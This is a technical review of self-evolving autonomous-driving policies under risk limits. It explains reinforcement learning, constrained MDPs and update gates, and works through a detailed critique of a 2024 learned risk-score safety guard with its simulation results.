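# Safe self-evolution of autonomous driving policies using data-driven risk models

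## What it means for a driving system to improve itself within a risk limit

A self-evolving driving system is vehicle software that improves its own driving policy from experience. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the vehicle perceives to an action, such as braking, holding the lane or pulling out to overtake. A learning algorithm changes the policy based on the outcomes of the system's own driving, instead of engineers rewriting it by hand when they find a fault. This is useful because traffic keeps producing situations nobody planned for, but the system makes errors as it learns by trial, and an error on the road can kill someone.

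"Self-evolution" is a recent and fairly loose term. *A Survey on Self-Evolving Autonomous Driving* (2023) defined it as a system's ability to improve its performance on its own. The survey linked this to the "data closed loop", in which vehicles record their driving, training on those records produces a better policy, and the vehicles receive that policy. According to the survey, driving algorithms at the time had no mechanism for improving continuously. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the term for a Tongji University method in which a learned risk score tightens or loosens the limits on a learning policy. The 2023 definition doesn't specify where the learning happens or how to tell whether performance has improved, and most of the difficulty lies in those two questions.

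### One lane change

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical grades on its own behaviour. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave their learning planner a simulated multi-lane road where a truck in the next lane suddenly cuts in fifteen metres ahead of the car.

The state is the policy's input at one instant. Here it is 21 numbers that give the car's own position and speed, plus the relative position and speed of up to six neighbouring vehicles. The action is the policy's output, here an acceleration between −5 and 2 m/s² and an angle for the front wheels. The policy receives a reward after each action, a single number for how well it is driving at that moment. Hu and colleagues award 1.5 for driving at the speed limit and proportionally less below it. They deduct points for jerky control and for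 short time gaps to the vehicles in front and behind, and they deduct 20 for a collision.

The return is the discounted sum of these rewards over a drive,

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

with a discount factor γ of 0.995, so that a reward 138 steps away counts about half as much as one now. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out the same scheme in general form, under the name Markov decision process: states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for which state follows which.

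The learner has to discover through exploration that changing lanes is a good response to the truck. Its policy assigns each possible action a probability, so it occasionally tries an unlikely action and can learn from the result. Early in training, the simulated car hit the truck. After about 18,000 simulation steps, it escaped into the next lane but then wobbled. After nearly 200,000, it changed lanes cleanly and picked up speed again. The early collisions provided useful data and were acceptable because they happened in a simulator.

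Hu and colleagues train with an actor-critic method, which uses two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value of a state, meaning the return expected from there on if the current policy keeps driving. Suppose the critic estimates a value of 200 at the moment of the cut-in. The car changes lanes, and the rewards from the next few steps plus the critic's estimate for the resulting state total 206. The difference of 6 is the advantage of changing lanes, and the update makes the actor more likely to choose that action in similar states. The critic learns by reducing the gap between its estimates and what followed. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a very common algorithm of this kind, also discourages large policy changes. Once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, here 20%, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training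 objective.

### Why more training can make a policy worse

One might expect practice to help, or at worst to do nothing. It can do damage, for several separate reasons.

Each update is based on only a sample of recent drives. Hu and colleagues point out that conventional algorithms change the policy in response to new experience without checking it against the old, so a run of lucky outcomes can pull the policy towards actions that are worse on average. In their tests, the PPO planner's return rose and fell during training. PPO limits the size of each update, but a small update can still make the policy worse.

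A small change in the network can also cause a large change in behaviour. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) found that, in networks trained to copy demonstrations, the reward could swing by more than half of its maximum between neighbouring training steps. The training loss, which the optimiser lowers, stayed smooth, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed these swings. Driving seems especially exposed to this problem, since missing the truck's bumper by ten centimetres and touching it are almost the same action but differ by 20 points in reward. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies policies near such a sudden drop in reward. One update can move the policy into a region where nearly every attempt scores the same, which gives it little information about how to recover. Capping the size of updates kept rewards high for 1,000 training epochs in all three repetitions at each setting,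 though it does not make their direction more accurate.

Networks that train for a long time can lose the ability to learn new things, an effect known as loss of plasticity. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites findings that PPO eventually collapses, and does so sooner when conditions keep changing. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), PPO controlled a simulated walking robot on ground whose slipperiness changed periodically, and its performance fell dramatically over successive changes. A modified version of PPO lost little performance over 100 million steps. A walking robot differs from a car, but a car that learns through several winters would also face repeated changes in how slippery the ground is.

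Finally, a real gain may not carry over to new places. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) let driving policies retrain in repeated rounds, then scored them in Boston, where no round had trained. Policies that had improved on the loop's own evaluation data got worse there. Even a judge that made no mistakes on the loop's own data would have kept 8 of 15 of them. More accurate scoring on that data cannot reveal this problem, called distribution shift, in which the situations a policy meets differ from those it trained on.

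### Three activities under one name

In its plainest sense, self-evolution means that a vehicle's policy changes in response to what it meets on the road, while it is driving. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes close, with nine rounds of real-world deployment in which an expert took over when necessary, but the retraining happened between deployments. When another vehicle cut in, the expert usually came to a complete stop, whereas the policy gradually learned to pass behind it. In *EvoAD*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave the network unchanged and add a memory of past scenes and outcomes, which corrects the planned path when a similar scene turns up. They tested this on a benchmark, using its score in place of feedback from real driving.

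Learning in simulation is different because exploration there harms nobody. It also fixes a weakness of copying human drivers. A policy that only imitates recordings makes small errors, drifts into situations that the recordings do not contain, and makes larger errors there. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* surveys closed-loop training, which addresses this by having the policy learn from the consequences of its own actions. The drawback is that simulators differ from the road. Both Tongji algorithms learned to drive in simulators.

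The name also covers central retraining, in which the vehicles don't learn by themselves. They drive with a fixed policy and send back data, and the developer trains a new policy and sends it to the fleet in a software release. According to Yang, Zhang and colleagues, end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into a planned path, typically stay frozen after deployment and are corrected through this costly cycle. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) tries to automate part of the work. Its method searches a policy's simulated drives for mistakes the policy could have recovered from and turns them into training targets, since expert labels for every situation would cost too much.

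It matters whether evidence comes from a vehicle that explores on the road or from central retraining, because the risks differ. A vehicle that explores on the road puts the people around it at risk while it learns. Central retraining can keep exploration off the road, but a bad release reaches every vehicle that installs it.

### What a risk limit limits

In road-vehicle safety, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. CCAM Taxonomy's *Risk* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, takes this definition from the standard ISO 26262. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a scraped bumper and a one-in-a-million chance of a death are both risks, and comparing them requires both probability and severity. The risk scores that driving algorithms compute are usually cruder: they should rise as a crash gets nearer, but they often include no estimate of severity.

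A collision penalty in the reward may not be enough to keep a driving policy safe. Under the weights used by Hu and colleagues, following the truck at 70% of the speed limit earns 1.05 per step for speed, and passing it to reach the limit earns 1.5. If the lane change carries a 1% chance of a collision, the expected penalty is 0.2, which the extra speed reward offsets in less than half a step. A crash that ends the drive also forfeits all later reward, which raises the expected loss, but a large enough gain in speed can still outweigh it.

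The constrained Markov decision process takes harm out of the bargain. It keeps a second account, a cost $c_t$ at each step, next to the reward $r_t$. In the form given by *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which drops the discounting because each drive has a fixed length $H$, the task is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\Big] \le \kappa .$$

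Here π is the policy, τ is a trajectory (one drive under that policy), 𝔼 is the average over drives and κ is the cost budget. A policy that exceeds this budget violates the constraint no matter how fast it drives.

The constraint applies only to an average. Suppose the limit is an average of two seconds per drive spent closer than the safe distance to another vehicle. A policy can meet this limit by spending two seconds too close on every drive, or by keeping a safe distance on 99 drives and tailgating for 200 seconds on the hundredth. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the guarantee as only statistical, since it does not prohibit individual violations.

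*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes the average-cost constraint from two stronger ones. A chance constraint requires the vehicle to stay in safe states for the whole drive with probability at least 1 − δ. A pointwise constraint requires safety at every step of every drive. Many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes satisfy only the average-cost constraint, so the word "safe" in a paper's title means little unless the reader knows which constraint the method satisfies.

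### Where a risk estimate can act

A safety guard checks each action the policy outputs and replaces those it classifies as unsafe, for instance by cancelling a lane change and braking. Because it operates while the policy is still exploring, it can prevent crashes that later testing could only record. However, the policy never learns what a blocked action would have led to. Yang, Li and colleagues argue that overcautious limits hinder learning in this way, and their adjustable limit is intended to avoid the problem.

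In each situation, a fallback gate compares the learned policy with a conventional one and gives control to the one with the better expected performance. Hu and colleagues use a rule-based driver model as the fallback, mainly as protection early in training, when the learned policy is poor. The comparison requires an estimate of how well the learned policy would perform in the current situation, but there is little data for this estimate when the situation is rare.

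Between drives, an update gate tests a newly trained candidate policy and lets it replace the current one only if it passes. Hu and colleagues require a lower bound on the candidate's return, at 90% confidence by default, to exceed the estimated return of the current policy. Huang and colleagues run the test on data hidden from training. When they tried it on candidates whose true gain they knew, it accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 deteriorations. The industrial counterpart is a readiness review. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes this review at the robotaxi company Waymo as an assessment of the risk that remains in a new deployment.

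The protection an update gate provides depends on the score it uses. Hu and colleagues formulate their problem as a constrained Markov decision process, but their constraint applies to the return, which combines speed and collisions in one sum. A candidate that drives faster and crashes slightly more often could therefore pass. The safety guard can also affect the update test. If it stays on, the result measures the policy and guard together, so a candidate that relies more on the guard than its predecessor did may look like an improvement.

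### How little a crash-free trial proves

Every such test is difficult because crashes are rare. If a policy crashes with probability $p$ in each episode, the chance of seeing no crash in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ episodes without a crash, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and for small $p$ the left side is close to $-np$, so the bound is about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications and credited the formula to Hanley.

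For 1,000 crash-free episodes the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, gives 0.299%. The trial therefore cannot rule out a policy that crashes about three times in every thousand episodes. If an episode is a one-kilometre drive, that rate is roughly 480,000 crashes per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, gives about 190 reported crashes over the same distance for human drivers in the United States.

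Test driving is an impractical way to verify a fatality rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driving system would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The rule also assumes that the episodes resemble the driving to come, and that the same policy drove all of them. A self-evolving system violates the second assumption because its policy changes. After each accepted update, the count restarts from zero unless the new policy's behaviour can be related to the old one's. A developer who changes the policy every month cannot wait for crash data to judge whether the change was safe, and has to rely on evidence available sooner, such as near misses, simulated drives or a risk score.

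## How the 2024 algorithm turns a learned risk score into a limit on actions

The 2024 algorithm from Tongji University computes a risk score every tenth of a second during a drive and uses it to limit how hard the car may accelerate or brake at that moment, rather than to judge a new policy. Yang, Li and colleagues wanted the learning policy to be free to experiment where a mistake would do little harm.

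*SAINT-ACC* (2021) had already described a cruise control that uses a learned component to tune a safety rule. The system has two reinforcement-learning agents and adjusts the parameters of its safety model to suit the traffic, which changes the gap to the car in front. The Tongji design also has two agents but divides the work differently. One drives only in simulation and produces the data used to train the network that learns the risk score. The other drives the vehicle, and its policy is the one that evolves.

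The design appeared as a preprint in August 2024, and a version followed in *Accident Analysis & Prevention* in 2025. Lu, Du and colleagues (2025) cite the journal version in their survey *Risk assessment in autonomous driving*. The equations and settings below come from the preprint.

### An agent that chooses how far ahead to plan

Both agents learn by soft actor-critic, an actor-critic method that adds a bonus for randomness in the choice of action so that the policy does not settle on one behaviour too early. The simulation-only agent receives the car's own motion and the relative positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles. It outputs a time T, a sideways offset and a speed. An output of 3 s, 3.5 m and 12 m/s means that in three seconds the car should be one lane over and travelling at 12 m/s. A smooth polynomial curve connects the car's present motion to that end point, and a simple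 controller steers the car along it.

The agent may choose a planning time T from 0.5 to 4.0 seconds, and a shorter time requires a much sharper manoeuvre. If the car has no sideways motion at the start or end, a 3.5 m lane change along the algorithm's fifth-degree polynomial needs a peak sideways acceleration of about $5.77 \times 3.5/T^2$. This is a gentle 1.3 m/s² for a four-second lane change and a violent 5 m/s² for a two-second one. At half a second it is 81 m/s², around eight times what tyres can deliver on a dry road.

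A driver with danger close by has to act quickly, so Yang, Li and colleagues treat a short planning time as a sign of risk. They describe this as modelling how humans perceive risk while driving. An advantage is that nobody has to define danger by hand or label thousands of scenes as safe or unsafe, because the labels come from the agent's own behaviour.

No term in the reward links the planning time T to danger. The agent gains reward for speed, loses 50 for a collision and loses 1 for every metre it strays from the centre of a lane. It learns to choose the planning times that have led to higher returns. A short T may well do that when a truck cuts in, but it also brings the car to its target speed sooner, which raises the return on an empty road. Where T hardly affects the return, the bonus for randomness favours spreading the choice over the whole range. The link between short planning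 times and danger is therefore a hypothesis about what this agent learned. The authors support it with pictures of a few scenes. In one, the score is higher during the first eight seconds, while pedestrians and vehicles pose a threat, and lower for the next sixteen.

### From planning time to risk score

Once the agent's return had stopped growing, the authors let it drive through simulated traffic with randomly varied parameters and recorded 300,000 pairs of scene and chosen T. At one pair per 0.1-second step, that is a little over eight hours of driving. They then trained a transformer to predict T from the scene, using the squared difference between the predicted and chosen times as the loss.

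A squared loss pushes the network towards an average. If the agent chose one second in half of a set of similar scenes and four seconds in the other half, the best prediction is 2.5 seconds, a planning time it never chose. The recordings also come from a trained agent that presumably drove fairly well, so they probably contain few scenes close to a crash. The evolving agent will get into such scenes early in its training, and the risk score has to work there despite the limited data.

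The network's prediction, written $\hat T$, becomes a percentage:

$$\text{risk score} = \frac{\hat T - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5}\times 100\%$$

The safety guard then converts the percentage back into a time, which it uses to set its limits:

$$T = 4.0 - \frac{7}{200}\times \text{risk score}$$

These formulas are inconsistent. Yang, Li and colleagues state that the guard should tighten its limits when the score is high, and the second formula accordingly turns a high score into a short $T$. But the first formula gives a high score to a long planning time, which should indicate a calm scene. Suppose the network predicts one second because a truck is cutting in. The score is then 14%, and the guard uses a $T$ of 3.5 seconds, as if the road were nearly clear. Substituting one formula into the other gives $T = 4.5 - \hat T$, so a shorter predicted time always gives the guard a longer one.

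This is probably a misprint, since the pictures show the score falling once the danger has passed. The obvious correction is to put $4.0 - \hat T$ in the numerator. The truck then gets a score of 86% and the guard a T of one second. But with this correction, the two formulas cancel exactly:

$$T = 4.0 - \frac{7}{200}\times\frac{4.0-\hat T}{3.5}\times 100 = \hat T$$

The percentage is useful for display but does not affect the limits. The guard uses T, the network's estimate of how far ahead the simulation-only agent would have planned in this scene. T is a single number for the whole scene, so the same T applies to every nearby vehicle, regardless of how much of a threat it poses.

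The 2024 algorithm distinguishes between vehicles by ranking their importance, using attention weights from inside its transformer. A transformer treats each vehicle as one item and computes, for every pair of items, a weight that sets how much information flows from one to the other. The algorithm represents each pair of vehicles by a 5 × 5 block of weights, adds up each block, and sorts the totals in the car's own row to rank the other vehicles. This ranking reuses weights the network already computes, but it has no training target of its own. The network learned only to predict a planning time, so the weights indicate which vehicles it used for that prediction. Those may include the vehicle most likely to cause a crash, but the training doesn't ensure that they do.

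### The safe critical acceleration

The evolving agent outputs a sideways offset and an acceleration. The guard judges the acceleration against a simple standard of safe driving. The gap to other vehicles in metres, measured along the road, should exceed 3.6 times the car's speed in metres per second. This is the rule of thumb that a driver should keep as many metres away as the speedometer shows in kilometres per hour. At 12 m/s it requires 43.2 m, while the familiar two-second rule would require 24 m.

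The safe critical acceleration is the constant acceleration that brings the gap to exactly this distance within the time T. For a vehicle ahead, let the present gap be $D$, the safe distance $S$, the car's speed $v$ and the other vehicle's speed $u$. If the other vehicle holds its speed, it covers $uT$ in that time, and the car covers $vT + \tfrac12 aT^2$. The gap at the end is therefore

$$D + uT - vT - \tfrac12 aT^2 .$$

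Setting this equal to $S$ and solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{2\,\big(D - S + T(u-v)\big)}{T^2}.$$

For a vehicle ahead, the result is a maximum acceleration, because any higher value would leave the car closer than the safe distance after T seconds. For a vehicle behind, the result is the minimum acceleration, or the hardest braking, that keeps that vehicle far enough away.

Take a car travelling at 12 m/s behind another at 10 m/s. The safe distance is 43.2 m, and the relative speed $u-v$ is −2 m/s. At a gap of 30 m and with T at 4 s, the ceiling is $2(30 - 43.2 - 8)/16$, or −2.65 m/s², so the car must brake. At 60 m it is $2(60 - 43.2 - 8)/16$, or 1.1 m/s², so the car may speed up a little. Shorter times give these values:

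| Gap to the car ahead | T = 4 s | T = 2 s | T = 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | −2.65 m/s² | −8.6 m/s² | −113.6 m/s² |
| 60 m | +1.1 m/s² | +6.4 m/s² | +126.4 m/s² |

A shorter T lowers the ceiling at 30 m, as intended, but raises it at 60 m, so the guard allows more acceleration in a scene that the network rates as more dangerous.

This happens because the formula gives the acceleration that makes the gap equal to the safe distance. When the gap is too small, less time means harder braking. When the gap is larger than necessary, the formula gives the acceleration that would use up the spare 16.8 m, which is absurdly large if the car has only half a second to do it. Yang, Li and colleagues discuss only the first case. They write that the car should slow down to reach the safe distance whenever another vehicle is ahead, which is true only if the car is already too close.

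The paper's settings also cap acceleration at 2 m/s² in either direction. At 30 m, all three ceilings in the table are below −2 m/s², so the car brakes as hard as the cap allows whatever the risk score. At 60 m, the four-second ceiling of 1.1 m/s² restricts acceleration, but the two shorter times remove that restriction. In this example, raising the risk score therefore has either no effect or the opposite of the intended effect.

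The mechanism works as described within a range of gaps. For these two speeds, with T at four seconds, the ceiling falls gradually from +2 m/s² at a gap of 67 m to −2 m/s² at 35 m. A high risk score makes the drop abrupt. With T at half a second, the ceiling falls from +2 to −2 m/s² within about half a metre, at a gap of roughly 44 m. This drop occurs about a metre beyond the safe distance because the car is still closing in. The shorter time gives a stricter limit than the longer one between 35 and 44 m and a looser one between 44 and 67 m. Outside this 35 to 67 m range, the cap makes the two limits the same.

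This may matter little for safety, because sixty metres behind a slightly slower car is not dangerous and the guard soon corrects itself. The formula uses the safe distance for the car's present speed, so a car that accelerated at 1.1 m/s² for the full four seconds would end up 43.2 m behind the other at 16.4 m/s, a speed for which the rule requires 59 m. But the guard recomputes the ceiling ten times a second, and the ceiling falls as the car speeds up. If the car ahead holds its speed and T stays at four seconds, the gap never drops below the current safe distance. The underlying rule is therefore reasonable for following another car. The weak part is the paper's addition, which adjusts T by a learned score.

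*Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) defines risk as the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would make an encounter collision-free. This acceleration increases as escape gets harder. The definition does not use T, so it has no time setting that could reverse the meaning of the measure.

### How the guard decides

At each step, the policy proposes a sideways offset and an acceleration. The guard computes a safe critical acceleration for every surrounding vehicle, then selects one value from the vehicles ahead as the upper limit on acceleration and one from the vehicles behind as the lower limit.

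The guard first checks the sideways movement. If the ceiling is lower than the floor, no acceleration can satisfy both. If the ceiling is below −2 m/s² or the floor is above 2 m/s², the car cannot satisfy that limit within the cap. In either case, the guard sets the sideways offset to zero, which keeps the car in its lane, and computes the limits again. It then checks the proposed acceleration and, if it is not between the floor and the ceiling, replaces it with the ceiling. As the paper describes it, this second check runs only when the first has failed. That would let a hard acceleration through whenever the sideways movement passed, so the working version presumably checks the acceleration every time.

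The selection of the ceiling looks wrong in the printed procedure. With several vehicles ahead, the car has to respect the lowest of their ceilings, and the procedure selects the highest. Suppose one vehicle is 40 m ahead and another, in the next lane, is 60 m ahead, both at 10 m/s. With T at four seconds, the nearer one requires the car to brake at 1.4 m/s² or more, and the farther one allows it to accelerate at 1.1. Taking the maximum means that the farther vehicle sets the limit. (For vehicles behind the car, the maximum is correct, because there the values are floors.)

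The importance ranking could soften this error. Before the guard compares the vehicles, it adds 0.92 times each one's importance value, plus 0.02, to its safe critical acceleration. If a high value means an important vehicle, this helps the important ones win the comparison, but how much depends on the scale, which the paper leaves unclear. On a scale from 0 to 1, the addition is at most 0.94 m/s², too little to close the 2.5 m/s² gap between the two vehicles in the example. If the value is a plain rank counted from 1, the third-ranked vehicle gets an extra 2.78 m/s² and the tenth an extra 9.22 m/s², so the ranking would often outweigh the differences in safe critical acceleration. A plain rank also normally gives the most important vehicle the number 1, so the addition would favour the less important ones.

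Replacing every rejected acceleration with the ceiling makes sense when the policy accelerates too much, but less sense when it brakes too hard. For example, with one car 60 m ahead at 10 m/s, another 50 m behind at 11 m/s, and T still at four seconds, the ceiling is +1.1 m/s² and the floor is −1.35 m/s². If the policy brakes at 1.8 m/s², it falls below the floor, and the rule as printed makes the car accelerate at 1.1 m/s². Substituting the floor would make the car brake at 1.35 m/s² instead.

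It is also unclear which vehicles count towards the limits. The formula for the safe critical acceleration has no sideways term, and the printed loop runs over all surrounding vehicles. If the loop is read literally, the truck fifteen metres ahead in Hu and colleagues' cut-in would lower the acceleration limit far below −2 m/s², and the guard would cancel the lane change that avoids the truck. But the guard recomputes its limits after cancelling a lane change, which would be pointless unless the vehicles it counts depend on the planned path. Most likely it counts those in the lanes that the path crosses.

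The published tests also suggest that the tested code differs from the printed procedure in at least some of these respects. Yang, Li and colleagues report that the guard intervened at a rate of 2.7% during training, in dense three-lane traffic. A guard that required 43 m of clear road ahead of and behind the car in every lane would surely have intervened far more often. A team that builds the guard from the paper may therefore end up with a different and possibly worse one.

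### What the policy learns behind the guard

The evolving policy has the same reward terms for speed, collisions and lane keeping, plus two more penalties. One discourages abrupt changes of action. The other subtracts 5 points whenever the system recognises a risk of collision, a tenth of the penalty for an actual crash. Training still does not include the crashes that blocked actions would have caused, but the policy is penalised for coming close to one.

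Soft actor-critic learns from stored records of state, action and reward, so what the policy learns from that penalty depends on which action is stored. If the record holds the policy's proposed action, the penalty counts against that action, and the policy becomes less likely to propose it again. If the record holds the guard's substitute, the penalty counts against the safe action instead. The policy can then still learn to avoid such situations, but it gets no direct signal about which action was wrong. The printed procedure overwrites the proposed action with the substitute, which suggests, but does not confirm, that the substitute is stored.

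The guard corrects actions during training and afterwards, but nothing in the algorithm tests the policy itself. Soft actor-critic updates the network's weights as experience comes in, and the updated network chooses the next action. The algorithm has no update gate and no step that restores earlier weights if the return falls. If an update makes the policy worse, the guard can stop some of the resulting bad actions, one at a time, for as long as the policy keeps producing them. The algorithm also has no fallback gate, since the same policy chooses the next action after the guard corrects one.

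Much therefore depends on the guard, which does not evolve. The network that predicts T is fixed after its own training, while the policy keeps changing and may take the car into kinds of traffic that the 300,000 recorded pairs do not cover. The network still outputs a number in such traffic, and the guard uses it like any other. The lower bound that Hu and colleagues use drops when data is scarce, which makes their planner more cautious, but the Tongji risk score has no comparable adjustment for its own uncertainty.

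### From the simulator to the road

The risk score comes entirely from simulation, but Yang, Li and colleagues want to use it on real roads. They justify this by how they built the training data. They used a high-fidelity simulator in which the other vehicles followed a realistic traffic-flow model, and they randomised the model's parameters so that the network would train on many kinds of traffic and generalise beyond any one of them.

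The network receives positions and speeds rather than camera images, so visual differences between simulated and real streets do not affect it. The simulation-only agent never controls the real vehicle, and small errors in the simulated steering or brakes should affect a rough estimate of danger less than they would affect direct control.

Even so, the transfer is an assumption. Varying the parameters of a traffic model does not produce a driver who is looking at a phone, or one who waves the car through and then pulls out anyway, unless the model already includes such behaviour. The planning times are also fitted to the simulated car, its reward and its surroundings. An agent trained among more aggressive drivers, or with a larger penalty for collisions, might plan differently in the same scene, which would change the risk score even though the danger was the same. On a real road, the positions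 and speeds come from sensors that can miss a vehicle or misjudge its speed. A network trained on exact simulated values has no experience of the danger these errors create.

One could test the assumption by computing the score on recorded human driving and checking whether it rises before near misses. The paper lists work with large sets of natural driving data as future research, so it does not settle whether the assumption holds.

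### Why the safety claim is empirical

Yang, Li and colleagues say that their method guarantees safety. They base this claim on simulated tests in which the car had no collisions, but the design includes no proof that a collision cannot happen. A proof would have to show that the guard always leaves the car in its feasible set, the states from which it can stay safe at every later time. The safe critical acceleration covers only the next T seconds, four at most, and does not account for whether the car can still avoid a crash after that. It also assumes that other vehicles hold their speed, though they often change speed in dangerous moments.

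The cap on acceleration widens this gap. Braking at 2 m/s² from 12 m/s takes six seconds and 36 m, so even with the longest planning time, the guard does not look far enough ahead to cover a full stop. Emergency braking in production cars is far stronger. In *Developing an improved automatic preventive braking system based on safety-critical car-following events* (2022), Zhou, Wang and colleagues found decelerations of 8.1 m/s² in two automatic emergency braking systems. At that rate, the same car would stop in about 9 m once the brakes took hold. Those systems still did not prevent every crash in the test events.

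Suppose a pedestrian steps into the lane 30 m ahead and stops there. With T at four seconds, the ceiling is −7.65 m/s², which requires much harder braking than the cap allows. The guard cancels any swerve that would still pass near the pedestrian and brakes as hard as it is allowed to. If the cap limits the guard's braking as well as the policy's, the car is still moving at about 5 m/s (18 km/h) when it reaches the pedestrian. A different risk score would not prevent this, because every value of T between 0.5 and 4 seconds gives a ceiling below −2 m/s² and therefore the same braking.

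## Simulation and test-track results for the 2024 algorithm and its predecessors

Around the time it developed the risk-score algorithm, the Tongji group built three other self-evolving driving systems that rely for safety on an optimiser using model predictive control. The optimiser predicts the car's motion over the next few seconds, looks for the controls that score best without breaking a set of constraints, applies the first step of that plan and repeats the process. These systems give some idea of how safe a learning car can be without a learned risk score.

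### Learning on top of an optimiser

*Evolutionary Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2024; first published online in 2023) uses learning only to choose the lane. A neural network estimates the return of each of three lanes and picks the lane with the highest estimate. The optimiser then checks whether it can find an acceleration that keeps the car at a safe distance from the vehicles around it. If it can, the car heads for the chosen lane; if not, the car stays in its current lane and the network receives a signal that the decision was bad. The reward covers only speed, because this masking of unsafe decisions is supposed to make a collision penalty unnecessary.

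The policy improved in simulation. In steady traffic at 20 or 40 km/h, the car's average speed rose to about 10 km/h above that of the surrounding vehicles. When those vehicles drove at varying speeds between 20 and 50 km/h, the car slowed down at first as it explored, then learned to overtake and reached about 57 km/h. When the engineers set shorter following distances in the optimiser, the car reached a slightly higher speed, and did so sooner.

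The safety evidence is more limited. A plot of the whole training period in 20 km/h traffic shows that the car never touched the vehicle ahead or behind in its lane. Yuan and colleagues do not compare their method with any other algorithm, and they left vehicle tests for future work.

*A Safe and Efficient Self-evolving Algorithm for Decision-making and Control* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, August 2024) presents a hybrid method, "Mechanism-Experience-Learning", that relies even less on learning. For each lane, a standard car-following model predicts where the car would be in three seconds. The network outputs a single number, the "driving tendency", which sets how strongly each of those positions attracts the optimiser's plan. The plan may not overlap the predicted position of another vehicle or come within 5 m of the vehicle ahead.

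The return levelled off after 4,000 to 6,000 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 7 to 10 minutes of driving, and the car had no collisions during training. The soft actor-critic policy used for comparison trained for a million steps, or nearly 28 hours. Much of this difference is because the network has little to learn, since it outputs one number and the reward explicitly favours steering towards the more open side of the road.

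The group tested the finished policy in 30 runs. It did the same for a third method from August 2024, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving*. That method starts from a network trained to imitate human drivers, lets reinforcement learning adjust its output, and passes the result to an optimiser. The papers give collision rates as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

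| Test | Driver | Runs with a collision, out of 30 | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid method | Reinforcement learning alone | 8 | 11.85 m/s |
| | Optimiser alone | 1 | 8.93 m/s |
| | Hybrid | 0 | 11.20 m/s |
| Imitation-based method | Reinforcement learning alone | 3 | 12.94 m/s |
| | Rule-based driver | 1 | 7.07 m/s |
| | Imitation plus optimiser | 2 | 9.28 m/s |
| | Full method | 0 | 9.33 m/s |

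The hybrid is almost certainly safer than reinforcement learning alone. If the two were equally dangerous, all eight collisions would occur with the same method by chance in only about one in 220 such tests. The three collisions in the other comparison are weaker evidence, because all three would occur with the same method by chance about one time in four. The difference between one collision and none is almost no evidence that either method is safer, and even a method with no collisions in 30 runs could have a collision rate of up to about 10%.

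The optimiser working alone had a collision even though it had the same collision constraints as the hybrid. The hybrid's paper credits those constraints for the collision-free training, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the hybrid's optimiser as providing safety guarantees. But the constraints apply to predicted positions, which are calculated by assuming that other vehicles hold their speed. If a vehicle changes speed, a plan can satisfy every constraint and still end in a crash.

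### What the risk score adds to a guard

Yang, Li and colleagues tested the risk-score algorithm in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a three-lane road. Other vehicles appeared at random up to 180 m ahead of the car and drove at 8 to 12 m/s. After about 100,000 training steps, the algorithm's average return rose steadily and passed that of every comparison method.

Their most useful experiment is an ablation, which changes or removes one part of a system to see what that part contributed. They replaced the guard's adaptive time T, which is set by the learned score, with a fixed time of 1, 3, 5 or 7 seconds. They also ran soft actor-critic with no guard. In the table, "training" covers the period when the policy was still changing, and "application" covers driving with the finished policy.

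| Measure | Stage | Adaptive T | T = 1 s | T = 3 s | T = 5 s | T = 7 s | No guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Training | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| | Application | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Average speed (m/s) | Training | 12.58 | 11.80 | 11.83 | 11.61 | 11.83 | 12.80 |
| | Application | 12.66 | 11.97 | 11.94 | 12.31 | 12.47 | 13.10 |
| Guard interventions | Training | 2.7% | 5.6% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 6.2% | – |
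| | Application | 2.2% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.3% | – |

The guard accounts for nearly all of the safety. Every guarded version drove without collisions after training, and the version whose guard used a fixed time of one second also had none during training. The learned score therefore prevented no more collisions than a well-chosen fixed time did.

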